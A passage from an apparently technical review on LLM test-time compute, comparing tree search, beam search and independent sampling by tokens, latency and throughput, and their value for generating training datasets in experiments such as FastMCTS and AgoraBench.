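Tree search can use the same number of tokens as independent sampling and still take longer, because some of its calls have to wait for the results of others. A token count doesn't include this waiting, so researchers have to time both methods on the same hardware. The few who have done this mostly timed one prompt at a time, which favours methods that run in parallel. But a developer producing a dataset can often process other prompts during the wait.

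### One long chain against many short ones

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using more compute on a question. In sequential scaling, the model generates one longer chain of reasoning. In parallel scaling, it generates several chains at once and takes a majority vote. The comparison used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the MATH-500 benchmark. To reach 83.3 per cent accuracy, sequential scaling needed about 2,500 tokens and parallel scaling about 21,600. Parallel scaling still reached that accuracy 1.6 times faster, because it generated about 16 times as many tokens per second.

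Memory traffic explains the difference. The weights of such a model take up 64 gigabytes, and the KV cache of a 1,024-token chain takes up 0.25 gigabytes. Generating 16 chains in parallel therefore moves about 68 gigabytes per step instead of 64.25, which is 6 per cent more data for 16 times as many tokens. Going from 1 chain to 16 improved accuracy by nearly 10 per cent and barely increased latency. With 64 chains, the cache was big enough to slow each step a little, and accuracy hardly improved further.

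The paper doesn't name the chip. A single chain ran at 22.7 tokens per second, which implies that the hardware moved at least 1.4 terabytes per second, so it was probably a data-centre chip or several smaller ones.

Speculative decoding can speed up a single chain by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, speculative decoding cut latency from 96.2 to 55.5 seconds and left accuracy at 75.0 per cent. Adding parallel chains raised accuracy to 82.3 per cent, with a latency of 57.2 seconds. Both techniques use the same idle arithmetic units, so too much of either slows the machine down.

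Wang and colleagues limit their argument to small and medium hardware. They write that on a large server handling hundreds or thousands of simultaneous requests, arithmetic is the bottleneck and tokens are a suitable budget. A developer generating a large dataset usually works under these conditions. Almost all of the ninefold difference in tokens would then carry over to server time, so the single long chain would use much less time on the server.

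### Choosing a method for each prompt

Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, let a program choose both the method and the number of candidates for each prompt. For each prompt, it picks the strategy with the highest utility U:

$$U = a - \lambda_T T - \lambda_L L$$

Here a is the chance of a correct answer, T is the number of output tokens and L is the latency in seconds, including scoring. The user sets the penalties λ_T and λ_L. Suppose beam search takes 40 seconds and has a 50 per cent chance of success, while best-of-N takes 5 seconds and has a 42 per cent chance. If λ_T is zero, the program switches from beam search to best-of-N when λ_L exceeds 0.23 percentage points of accuracy per second.

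The program can't measure success, token count or latency before it runs a method, so it predicts them. A small neural network estimates the chance of success from the prompt and the method's settings. For token count and latency, the program uses each strategy's average on the training prompts. Huang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, on one A100 chip.

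When penalties were low, the program often chose beam search and large numbers of candidates. As the penalty on latency rose, it sent most prompts to lighter methods and used fewer candidates. A higher penalty on tokens had a similar effect. With no token penalty, the program could reach nearly 50 per cent accuracy at about 40 seconds per prompt. It balanced accuracy against latency and token use better than any fixed strategy.

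The reward model is nearly five times as large as the policy model, but the token count T includes only the policy model's output. The reward model's work therefore adds to the measured time L but not to T.

The timings also come from running one prompt at a time, with only that prompt's candidates in the batch. For offline generation, a developer could set λ_L to zero and replace T with accelerator time measured on a fully loaded server. The program would then probably choose beam search more often than it does with a latency penalty. The predictor takes little compute per new prompt, whereas Snell and colleagues used 2,048 samples per question to estimate difficulty. But its training data came from running many strategies repeatedly on each training prompt, and the budget should include that compute too.

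### How far tokens and seconds separate

*StarOR* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports tokens and time for the same runs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model translated word problems from the OptMATH benchmark into programs for an optimisation solver. In the paper's version of best-of-N, the model wrote N programs in one batch, the machine ran them in parallel, and the most common result became the answer.

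The rows from best-of-60 down are from a separate comparison with similar token allowances. StarOR is a Monte Carlo tree search that builds each program in four stages. After each expansion, it trains a small, temporary set of extra weights on that one problem. AutoFormulator is also a tree search, but it leaves the model unchanged. The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages, and the hourly figures assume that the same machine works on one problem at a time.

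| Method | Output tokens | Seconds | Accuracy | Correct per million tokens | Correct per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 8,600 | 37.2 | 12.5% | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| Best-of-4 | 17,400 | 46.4 | 15.9% | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Best-of-8 | 36,100 | 62.9 | 20.3% | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| Best-of-16 | 71,300 | 81.6 | 21.9% | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| Best-of-32 | 141,800 | 104.2 | 24.9% | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Best-of-60 | 265,000 | 119.8 | 30.7% | 1.2 | 9.2 |
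| AutoFormulator | 129,400 | 317.2 | 13.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| StarOR | 117,400 | 209.1 | 33.5% | 2.9 | 5.8 |

As N increased from 2 to 32, the number of tokens grew by a factor of 16.5 but the time by a factor of only 2.8. Each doubling of N roughly doubled the tokens but added only 25 to 36 per cent to the time. Some of the added time was probably spent waiting for the longest program, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a very long one.

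The ranking of StarOR and best-of-60 depends on whether compute is measured in tokens or time. StarOR produced about 2.5 times as many correct answers per million tokens as best-of-60, but best-of-60 produced 1.6 times as many per hour as StarOR. Best-of-N with a small N did best on both measures because it moves on to a new problem sooner. A small N suits a developer with plenty of prompts and a way to check the answers, although the correct answers would come mostly from easy problems.

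StarOR needed about seven rounds per problem, and each round spent roughly 22 seconds on generation, 7 seconds on training and 1 second on running programs. Without training, it would still take about 167 seconds, so most of its extra time over best-of-60 comes from having to run the rounds one after another.

StarOR's accuracy is only 2.8 points higher than best-of-60's, a difference of fewer than five of the 166 problems. In a single run without the training, the same search scored 28.3 per cent, between best-of-32 and best-of-60, so StarOR's lead may depend on the training rather than the search. Li and colleagues don't claim that total compute was equal, because the methods used different numbers of tokens and only StarOR performed training updates.

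### Why tree search is slow on real hardware

The code that manages the search tree takes almost no time to run. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports a profile in which text generation takes more than 99 per cent of the time per tree and managing the tree takes a few milliseconds. The delays come from the order in which the model has to generate text and from the memory needed for the branches.

*Breaking the Reward Barrier* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how waiting for scores delays search. In beam search and similar methods, the program can't choose which branches to extend until it has scored every branch in the current layer. If three branches end after 50 tokens and one after 200, the three short ones wait for the long one. The batch also shrinks as branches finish, so each fetch of the weights produces fewer tokens. In Monte Carlo tree search, each iteration depends on the scores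 from the previous one. In the paper's measurements, a step typically had only 50 to 100 tokens, but a search could need hundreds of steps.

In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured waiting time in beam search. They ran a 3-billion-parameter policy model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model on one A100, with one problem at a time and four or eight beams. Waiting took up a median of about 20 to 55 per cent of the running time, depending on the benchmark and the number of beams, and a larger share on harder problems.

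A wide search also slows down when its branches need more KV cache than the chip can hold. *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* (2025) finds that the problem is worse on small devices, where the policy model and the verifier compete for memory too.

### What faster systems recover

One remedy is to extend a finished branch before the others have been scored, on the assumption that it will survive. Zhong and colleagues' system, SPEX, predicts which branches the search will need and divides spare capacity among them. It also stops very deep branches once confidence in an answer is high enough. Zhong and colleagues report that SPEX made several tree searches 1.2 to 3 times as fast, or up to 4.1 times when combined with speculative decoding.

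The same idea can slow generation on a busy server. Jeong and colleagues found that, with four beams, a simple version of speculative search doubled the average number of active branches per request from about three to six. It also made two to three times as many calls to the reward model. It reduced the time per output token when there were few requests, but was slower than ordinary beam search with more than eight concurrent requests.

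Their own system, SpecScale, adds three changes:

- It drops a branch as soon as enough others have higher scores.
- It computes the next-token probabilities only once for branches whose text is still identical. About 25 to 50 per cent of the tokens were common to several branches.
- It collects scoring requests from different prompts and processes them in larger batches.

On MATH problems with eight beams, SpecScale generated 1.51 times as many tokens per second as ordinary beam search with the 3-billion-parameter model, and 1.43 times as many with a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy stayed about the same. Jeong and colleagues submitted all the problems at once in this test, as an offline job would. But they measured throughput in tokens rather than finished answers, and they didn't include independent sampling.

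ETS, the search method that Hooper and colleagues proposed, reduces the memory needed for branches. At each step, it keeps the set of branches S that maximises

$$w(S) - \lambda_b\, v(S) + \lambda_d\, c(S)$$

All three quantities are shares between 0 and 1. The first, w(S), is the share of continuations that REBASE would give to branches in S, and v(S) is the share of nodes in the current tree that S needs. ETS also groups branches with similar meaning into clusters, and c(S) is the share of clusters with at least one branch in S. The first term favours high scores, the second penalises memory use, and the third keeps the search from discarding every branch that takes a different approach. The constants λ_b and λ_d weight the last two terms.

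With a 34-billion-parameter model and a width of 256, ETS used a KV cache 1.8 times smaller than REBASE's and had 1.4 times the throughput on H100 chips. It scored 52.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 52.0 for REBASE. Hooper and colleagues timed both methods with 4 to 32 parallel threads and used the best setting for each, so the throughput gain should largely carry over to batch generation. However, REBASE is a slow baseline that took much longer in their tests than ordinary beam search at the same width.

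### A timed comparison with independent sampling

In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) timed a search method, Gambit, against independent sampling. Gambit starts 256 chains of reasoning on one B300 chip and can branch from a chain once it is 12,000 tokens long. At regular intervals, it drops the 16 lowest-scoring chains and starts new branches from the 16 highest-scoring ones, which keeps the chip busy. A small network scores the chains from the policy model's internal state, so scoring needs very little compute.

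Gambit was more than twice as fast as generating 256 independent chains. In one example, the independent chains filled the chip's memory, and the resulting queue roughly tripled their latency. With the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model on HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, Gambit used 1.75 million tokens per problem and scored 75.8 per cent, compared with 5.56 million tokens and 73.3 per cent for the independent chains. Gambit saved proportionally less time than tokens because more of its chains ran long, and each chain must still be generated one token at a time.

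Each problem ran alone on the chip, so the shorter time also means less accelerator time. This is some of the best evidence that search can be faster than sampling in practice, but the 256-sample baseline was probably larger than necessary, since majority voting tends to stop improving well before that point. Gambit's token budget on HMMT-25 would be enough for about 81 independent chains, and Yang and colleagues didn't report how well majority voting performed with that many.

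The scorer also accounts for much of the gain. On HMMT-24 with a 4-billion-parameter model, majority voting scored 50.8 per cent and Gambit 65.0. STEP, which uses the same scorer to drop weak chains but never starts new branches, scored 61.7 and was about as fast as Gambit. Branching therefore added 3.3 points, and Gambit used about a quarter fewer tokens than STEP. Gambit's finished chains are less useful in a dataset than the same number of independent ones, because many share a long beginning.

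### Filling idle time in offline generation

Throughput depends on how many prompts a server processes at once as well as on how long each one takes. In a steady state,

$$\text{prompts finished per second} = \frac{\text{prompts in progress}}{\text{average latency in seconds}}$$

If sampling takes 20 seconds per prompt and the server has 50 prompts in progress, it finishes 2.5 prompts per second. A tree search that takes 40 seconds per prompt can match this rate with 100 prompts in progress, provided the chip has enough idle capacity and enough memory for 100 trees. Waiting for scores then barely reduces throughput, because the chip works on other prompts in the meantime.

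In the earlier worked example, the baseline for refinement at equal latency was about 500 independent answers. When other prompts fill the hardware, the fair baseline is again about 5 to 10 answers.

Jeong and colleagues' results support this reasoning. Speculative search helps only if the chip has spare capacity, and their simple version lost its advantage at just over eight concurrent requests. Other prompts had apparently used up most of the idle time by then.

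Adding prompts doesn't remove the extra computation, however. In Jeong and colleagues' breakdown of ordinary beam search with a 7-billion-parameter policy model and a reward model of the same size, generation took about 65 per cent of the running time, scoring 28 per cent, and other work 7 per cent. If a majority vote generated the same number of tokens just as efficiently, it would need only the generation time, and beam search would use about 1.5 times as many accelerator-hours. Best-of-N with a reward model would fall between the two.

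Dataset developers disagree about how practical tree search is. *SCAN* (2025), which labels the steps of mathematical solutions, found Monte Carlo tree search inefficient for large-scale data because its steps depend on one another and its trees use a lot of memory. *SCAN* used plain Monte Carlo sampling instead and produced 197,000 examples in 374.5 GPU-hours, or about 526 per GPU-hour, but it doesn't give a comparable figure for tree search. *FastMCTS* (2025) runs many searches asynchronously to keep the inference server supplied with large batches. This largely answers the objection about sequential steps, because the steps of different trees don't depend on one another, but it doesn't answer the objection about memory.

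Very few published studies measure search and independent sampling on the same hardware with many prompts running at once. *Long Live The Balance* (2026) does, and reports that a tree method produced 12 attempts per problem instead of 8 with the same token budget. The tree method took longer per problem than independent sampling, but the gap narrowed when more trees ran in parallel, as the argument about idle time predicts. The study uses mathematics and science questions, so for open-ended alignment data, a developer would have to run a pilot with both methods on a fully loaded server and count usable examples per accelerator-hour.

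### When a dataset still has to wait

Latency matters when later work can't start until every answer is finished. The clearest case is synchronous reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a batch of rollouts and trains on them before starting the next batch. *RollPacker* (2025) measured each stage's share of training step time, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. Generating rollouts took about 70 per cent, scoring them 5 to 13 per cent, and updating the model 21 to 23 per cent.

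A few long answers can delay the whole batch. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 rollouts in which 80 per cent ended within 3,000 tokens, while 5 per cent could run up to the limit. If the limit were 16,000 tokens, at least 80 per cent of the batch's slots could be empty for the last 13,000 steps. An ordinary server would fill them with new prompts, but a synchronous trainer has to update the model first. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that the resulting idle time can exceed 60 per cent of rollout time.

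A tree search can lengthen the wait before a model update because its rounds run one after another. The trainer could start new rollouts without waiting, but some of them would then come from an older version of the model, which can make training unstable. A similar delay occurs, less often, when a developer alternates between generating a preference dataset and training on it. If each round of generation contains many thousands of prompts, work on other prompts can fill most of the idle time, and only the last few searches delay training.

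## Experiments that train on searched or sampled solutions

Some researchers have trained models on the resulting datasets rather than only counting correct answers. Nearly all such experiments with demonstration data use mathematics, because a program can check the final answers and similar questions can test the trained model. A few cover code or general instructions, but none of the experiments below measures whether the trained model is honest or refuses dangerous requests.

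### Training on solutions from a tree search

*FastMCTS* compares a tree search with rejection sampling at a similar number of generated tokens. In both cases Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters wrote solutions to 46,000 hard English problems and 50,000 Chinese ones. Rejection sampling drew 30 independent solutions to each English problem and 24 to each Chinese one. The tree search worked as follows:

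1. The model writes three complete solutions. The program splits them into steps and stores every step as a node.
2. The program moves down the tree with the UCT rule. It stops early at a node from which solutions almost always or almost never succeed. Elsewhere, it explores more widely below nodes with a high success rate.
3. The model writes two new solutions from the chosen node. Ordinary MCTS would throw these completions away after scoring them, but this program keeps them.
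4. A judge compares each solution with the reference answer and checks the steps, and the program updates the success rates.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 another 14 times, which gives 33 finished solutions in total.

| Per problem | Rejection sampling | FastMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| English: finished solutions | 30 | 33 |
| English: generated tokens | 27,800 | 26,200 |
| English: correct solutions | 3.46 | 5.88 |
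| Chinese: finished solutions | 24 | 33 |
| Chinese: generated tokens | 18,200 | 17,400 |
| Chinese: correct solutions | 8.15 | 13.70 |

Tree search completed more solutions with fewer tokens because its branches share their beginnings. If its solutions were as long as the sampled ones, each reused about 130 tokens on the English problems and 230 on the Chinese ones, or 14 and 30 per cent of its text. In a separate test on 300 competition problems, both methods had 25 attempts per problem. Tree search found an average of 7.95 correct solutions per problem, against 7.22 for sampling, and solved 61.7 per cent of the problems, against 61.3, so most of its advantage disappeared in this test.

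The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the English solutions, with different caps on the number of correct solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 49.7 per cent.

| Cap per problem | Sampled examples | Accuracy | Searched examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,000 | 52.4% | 132,000 | 54.8% |
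| 10 | 167,000 | 52.0% | 223,000 | 54.7% |
| 16 | 197,000 | 52.7% | 288,000 | 55.6% |

The 3.9-point gain in the paper's abstract matches the table only if the model trained on searched solutions also receives a second round of training on preference pairs from the search trees. With training on demonstrations alone, the largest gain is 2.9 points.

### What the comparison held equal

The methods generated nearly equal numbers of tokens, but the largest searched dataset had 46 per cent more examples. Every model trained for three epochs, so more examples meant more training. By the common estimate of 6P FLOPs per training token, where P is the number of parameters, the extra training took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly what tree search had saved by generating fewer tokens. Total compute was therefore still similar, before counting input and judging.

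Dataset size doesn't explain the result. Training on 197,000 sampled examples worked no better than training on 111,000, and 132,000 searched examples beat 197,000 sampled ones by 2.1 points. The cap of five solutions per problem removes most of the difference on easy problems, where both methods find plenty of solutions. The 21,000 extra searched examples must therefore come from problems for which sampling found fewer than five. This may be a real benefit of search, but independent sampling can also make more attempts on hard problems, and the baseline used the same number for every problem.

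The appendices list the 72-billion-parameter judge among the settings for all sampling, so the baseline probably used it too. The token counts leave out the judge's computation, which was greater for the tree search because there were 10 per cent more solutions to judge in English and 38 per cent more in Chinese.

*FastMCTS* describes two other aids only for the tree. First, each new branch gets a different random set of worked examples before the question. The paper attributes the tree's higher share of solved problems to these examples, which plain sampling could also have used. They add input tokens that the table doesn't count, and because they come before the question, they prevent a prefix cache from reusing the partial solution. Second, when a problem had too many correct solutions, the program chose searched solutions from different branches but sampled ones at random. Even the comparison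 with a cap of five therefore tests the combined effect of search, varied prompts and selection.

The gain also depends on very few test questions. With a cap of 16, the searched data gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and 7.5 on AMC 2023. The percentages imply sets of 30 and 40 questions, so each gain is three questions. Together, these two gains account for about three quarters of the average improvement. The other six benchmarks improved by an average of 1.0 point with this cap and 1.3 points with a cap of five. On the Chinese data, the searched set had 502,000 examples against 305,000, and the model trained on it answered one more of 69 university entrance questions correctly.

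The dataset sizes don't quite match the published averages. At 3.46 correct solutions for each of 46,000 problems, sampling would have produced at most 159,000 examples, fewer than the 197,000 in the largest set. The searched set has a smaller discrepancy in the same direction. The experiment is fairly good evidence that tree search finds more correct solutions per generated token, but much weaker evidence that the trained model benefits from the search itself.

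### More answers from a smaller model

A developer can also get more solutions from a fixed budget by using a smaller model. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, made the case for this with the Gemma2 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. If both write answers of the same length, equal FLOPs give

$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\,S_{\text{large}}$$

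where S is the number of answers per prompt and P the number of parameters. The smaller model therefore writes three solutions for each one from the larger. They removed solutions with wrong final answers and trained three models on each dataset, for a fixed number of steps. The table shows how much higher each figure was with the smaller model's data. The differences in trained accuracy are relative, so they are smaller in percentage points.

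| | MATH, 3 v 1 | MATH, 30 v 10 | GSM8K, 3 v 1 | GSM8K, 30 v 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct solution | 11% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Different correct solutions per problem | 86% | 125% | 134% | 158% |
| Accuracy of trained Gemma 7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy of trained Gemma2 9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | No difference |
| Accuracy of trained Gemma2 27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

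The last row is surprising because the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own. The weaker model's solutions had a higher false-positive rate, which is the share of solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. People who rated 50 solutions from each model put the rate 7 per cent higher on MATH and 2 per cent higher on GSM8K. That sample is small, but an automatic check of 500 solutions gave similar results. Models trained on the weaker model's solutions still did not reason wrongly more often than the others.

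When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each model, training on the smaller model's data gave worse results than training on the larger model's. The ranking therefore depended on whether they matched the number of solutions or the compute. In another test, keeping only one correct solution per problem out of 30 attempts reduced the benefit, and making only one attempt reduced it further. This suggests that solving more problems and having several solutions to each both matter.

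The smaller model's advantage shrinks when the larger model already solves most of the problems. On GSM8K, with ten samples from the larger model and thirty from the smaller, the smaller model solved only 1 per cent more problems, and the trained models performed almost equally well. On a small set of programming tasks, the two models solved a similar number of problems at the higher budget, and Gemma 7B improved more when trained on the larger model's data. The FLOP formula also leaves out memory traffic and the work of checking three times as many answers. That checking takes negligible compute with an answer key, but a judge adds a meaningful amount.

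### Strong solvers are not always good teachers

Later work supports part of this result but did not repeat the experiment. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 teachers, models that write training data for a smaller student. Each teacher wrote 16 answers per prompt, so the comparison matched the number of answers but not the compute. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, the rank correlation between teacher accuracy and student accuracy was only 0.11. The most accurate teacher, Llama 70B, produced a student with 44.5 per cent accuracy, 7.7 points below the best student. On MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter student, the most accurate teacher's student scored 5.9 points below the best.

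In one comparison at a fixed sampling temperature, the best teacher was Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. By the formula above, it could have generated about 23 answers with the compute the 70-billion-parameter model used for one. Matching compute would probably have increased its advantage, although results from students this small may not predict what a large one would learn.

One possible reason is that a correct solution can be too unlike what the student would write. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) looks for solutions that are both correct and "reachable", and selects

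$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{C}(q)} \pi_S(\tau \mid q)$$

Here 𝒞(q) is the set of correct solutions to question q, and π_S(τ | q) is the probability that the student would write solution τ. A student trained on steps it would rarely write may later depart slightly from them, and over a long solution these departures can lead it to partial answers it never saw in training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead tests the fit between solution and student by giving the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. This fit may matter for tree search, which can find solutions that plain sampling would almost never produce. *FastMCTS* doesn't settle whether it does, because neither of its datasets came from the 7-billion-parameter student.

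A small sample can help a developer choose a teacher before spending the main budget. The GRACE score of Panigrahi and colleagues uses the student's gradients, which are the parameter changes that each example would cause in training. The program divides the sample into C parts and computes

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \operatorname{Tr}\left(\hat{\Sigma}_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\right)$$

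The matrix Σ_i describes the size and direction of the gradients in part i, and Σ̂_{−i} describes the directions of the gradients in all the other parts. The score is high when part i has large gradients in directions that the rest of the data rarely covers, and a lower score predicts a better teacher. Selecting by this score with 2,048 answers per teacher, a sixtieth of the full dataset, gave a teacher within 0.3 points of the best on GSM8K and within 3.9 on MATH. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) used a different score and only 200 solutions per candidate to select teachers close to the best. Such trial samples belong in the budget, but they are small compared with generating full datasets from every teacher.

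### Comparing data generators across tasks

The benchmark AgoraBench extends the comparison beyond mathematics. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, had six models each produce 10,000 examples in nine settings. The settings combined mathematics, code and instruction following with three tasks: writing new prompts and answers, answering given prompts, and improving existing examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and measured the performance gap recovered:

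$$\text{PGR} = 100 \times \frac{a_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{reference}} - a_{\text{base}}}$$

The reference is Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a value of 50 means that training on 10,000 examples produced half the improvement that Meta's full training did.

| Generator | Own benchmark average | PGR, all settings | PGR, new instruction data | Price per million output tokens |
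|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 29.5 | 46.1 | $10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 23.6 | 40.1 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 19.2 | 18.0 | $0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 11.3 | 7.4 | $1.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 14.1 | 6.5 | $0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 15.9 | 6.2 | $0.055 |

Kim and colleagues found no strong relation between how well a model solves problems and how useful its generated data is. The smallest Llama model was a better data generator than the largest on average, at about a thirtieth of the price. With only six generators, however, a moderate relation might not show up in the overall averages.

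New instruction data, which is closest to ordinary alignment data, is an exception. On this data, the six generators rank in the same order as they do by problem-solving skill. The two instruction benchmarks use language models as judges, which may prefer the style of the strongest models. Still, applying the mathematics result to open-ended answers without testing it would be risky.

Again, the same number of examples can cost very different amounts depending on which model generates them. At the prices in the table, 50,000 examples from GPT-4o mini cost less than a third as much as 10,000 from GPT-4o. Training on the GPT-4o mini examples also produced a better model in both mathematics and instruction following.

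### New answers or new prompts

A developer can also use the budget to generate new prompts instead of more answers to existing ones. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, with Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher and Llama 2 7B as the student. An extra answer to an existing prompt takes one query. They assumed that a new prompt takes two, one to write it and one to answer it.

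Their tables list accuracy by number of examples. At equal numbers of queries, new answers therefore have to compete with half as many examples built on new prompts. On GSM8K, the student's accuracy was:

| Original prompts | Strategy | 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | New answers | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| 100 | New prompts | 33.0% | 37.8% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
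| 1,000 | New answers | 41.0% | 47.5% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| 1,000 | New prompts | 36.4% | 43.0% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| 7,500 | New answers | 47.7% | 52.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| 7,500 | New prompts | 37.4% | 45.4% | 58.9% | 66.5% |

Generating new answers to existing prompts works better when there are few queries per original prompt, and generating new prompts works better when there are many. Chan and colleagues fitted curves to results on school mathematics, database queries and science questions. With 100 original prompts, new prompts became better at 27 to 51 queries per prompt. With 1,000, they became better at an average of 17.6. Generating more answers to the same few prompts can also reduce accuracy. On the database task with 100 prompts, accuracy fell from 49.3 per cent with 10,000 answers to 40.7 per cent with 100,000.

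These ratios don't transfer directly to hard problems. The teacher was right on about 95 per cent of GSM8K questions, so 17 queries gave about 16 correct answers. In the *FastMCTS* experiment, 30 attempts at an English problem gave only 3.5 correct answers, so more attempts may have been worthwhile. But raising the cap from 5 to 16 solutions added only 0.8 points with the searched data and 0.3 with the sampled data. A developer in that position should at least try spending part of the search budget on new problems.

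New prompts have their own drawbacks. Chan and colleagues also had the model check that each new question was answerable, which could add a query. When a much weaker model wrote the questions, the student's accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. A new question also lacks a reference answer, which a rephrased question can keep from the original.

### Three measures of yield

These experiments rank methods by different kinds of yield. Let m be the number of usable examples, t the cost in tokens or another unit, and Δa the trained model's gain in accuracy. Then

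$$\frac{\Delta a}{t} = \frac{m}{t} \times \frac{\Delta a}{m}$$

The accuracy gained per unit of compute (the inverse of the compute needed per point of accuracy) equals the number of examples produced per unit of compute times the accuracy gained per example. A method can therefore produce more examples for the same compute and still be the worse choice if each example adds too little accuracy.

Chan and colleagues' results for 1,000 original GSM8K prompts show how the ranking can change. The student started at 15.0 per cent, and cost is measured in queries.

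| | New answers, 10,000 queries | New prompts, 10,000 queries | New answers, 100,000 queries | New prompts, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per query | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Points gained | 32.5 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 46.3 |
| Points per 1,000 examples | 3.3 | 5.6 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Points per 1,000 queries | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

New answers always yield more examples per query than new prompts, but less accuracy per example. Accuracy per query is higher for new answers at the small budget and for new prompts at the large one. The table also shows that the first points of accuracy are much easier to gain than later ones. Any method therefore looks more efficient when the budget is small, so these ratios should be compared only at equal budgets.

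Counting the correct answers in a search tree can mislead even more, as the AIME results of Miyamoto and colleagues showed. On the hardest MATH500 problems, with Qwen2.5 7B and 30,000 output tokens per problem, their search found 2.8 times as many correct answers as independent sampling, but its final accuracy was only 0.9 points higher. They acknowledge that the search may leave more problems without any finished answer, which matters if a dataset needs a solution for each problem. They didn't train a model on the answers, so we don't know how much the extra correct ones would help training.

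The compute total t should include training when methods produce datasets of very different sizes. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) used a tree search and a strong model that analysed its results to produce 30,000 examples, compared with about 590,000 for common sampling methods. Training one model took 10 GPU-hours instead of 192. Producing the data took more compute with the search, and the paper estimates that the savings in training make up for this after two models. Each model saves 182 GPU-hours, so the extra compute for the data was presumably no more than about 364 GPU-hours. A developer who trains only once might therefore do better with the sampled data, but one who trains many models to try different settings would use less compute overall with the searched data.

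The relative size of the models also matters. In the *FastMCTS* experiment, the generator was ten times as large as the student, and generating the solutions took roughly five times as many FLOPs as training on them. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) studies the opposite situation in pretraining. It counts generation and training in one FLOP budget and finds that the best share of rewritten text rises with the budget, because generating the text takes less compute relative to training as the model being trained grows.

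### Data without an answer key

Bansal and colleagues withheld the answer key for MATH to imitate prompts without a checkable answer. Without the key, more than 65 per cent of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and filtering with a language model as judge reduced this to about 25 per cent. With or without the judge, the larger model's data trained slightly better models, so the smaller model's advantage disappeared.

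The result was different for two stronger models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. For the same price, Flash could write 35 solutions for each one from Pro, and its solutions were better training data both with and without filtering. But without filtering, two of the three student models learned more from 5 Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

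Filtering seems to matter less when the teacher is usually right. Chan and colleagues found no significant benefit from removing wrong answers on the database task, where about a tenth of the prompts had no correct answer. Panigrahi and colleagues also saw little effect. Neither result is strong evidence about safety data, where a few dangerous answers could do more harm than the same number of arithmetic errors.

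Bansal and colleagues also trained models on answers to 5,000 general instructions, again with 35 answers from Flash for each one from Pro. Gemma2 9B scored 12.8 per cent higher, in relative terms, on IFEval when trained on the Flash data. IFEval checks explicit requirements that a program can verify, such as length or format. It doesn't measure whether advice is sound, so a dangerous answer that met those requirements would get full marks.

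Not having an answer key is probably worse for tree search than for sampling. If *FastMCTS* used a judge instead of an answer key, and the judge preferred needless refusals, rejection sampling would keep too many of the refusals it drew. Tree search would do the same, and would also use its remaining compute budget to generate more of them.

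## Experiments that train on preference and safety pairs

A demonstration is only as useful as its answer, so tree search improves demonstrations only if it finds good answers. With preference pairs, DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. Search or refinement could help by finding a better preferred answer than sampling does on the same budget, or by producing a pair whose difference shows more clearly what the model should change. The second benefit is possible even if sampling finds equally good answers with less compute. *FastMCTS* can't separate the two effects because it used a second round of training on pairs only with the searched data.

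### What DPO learns from a pair

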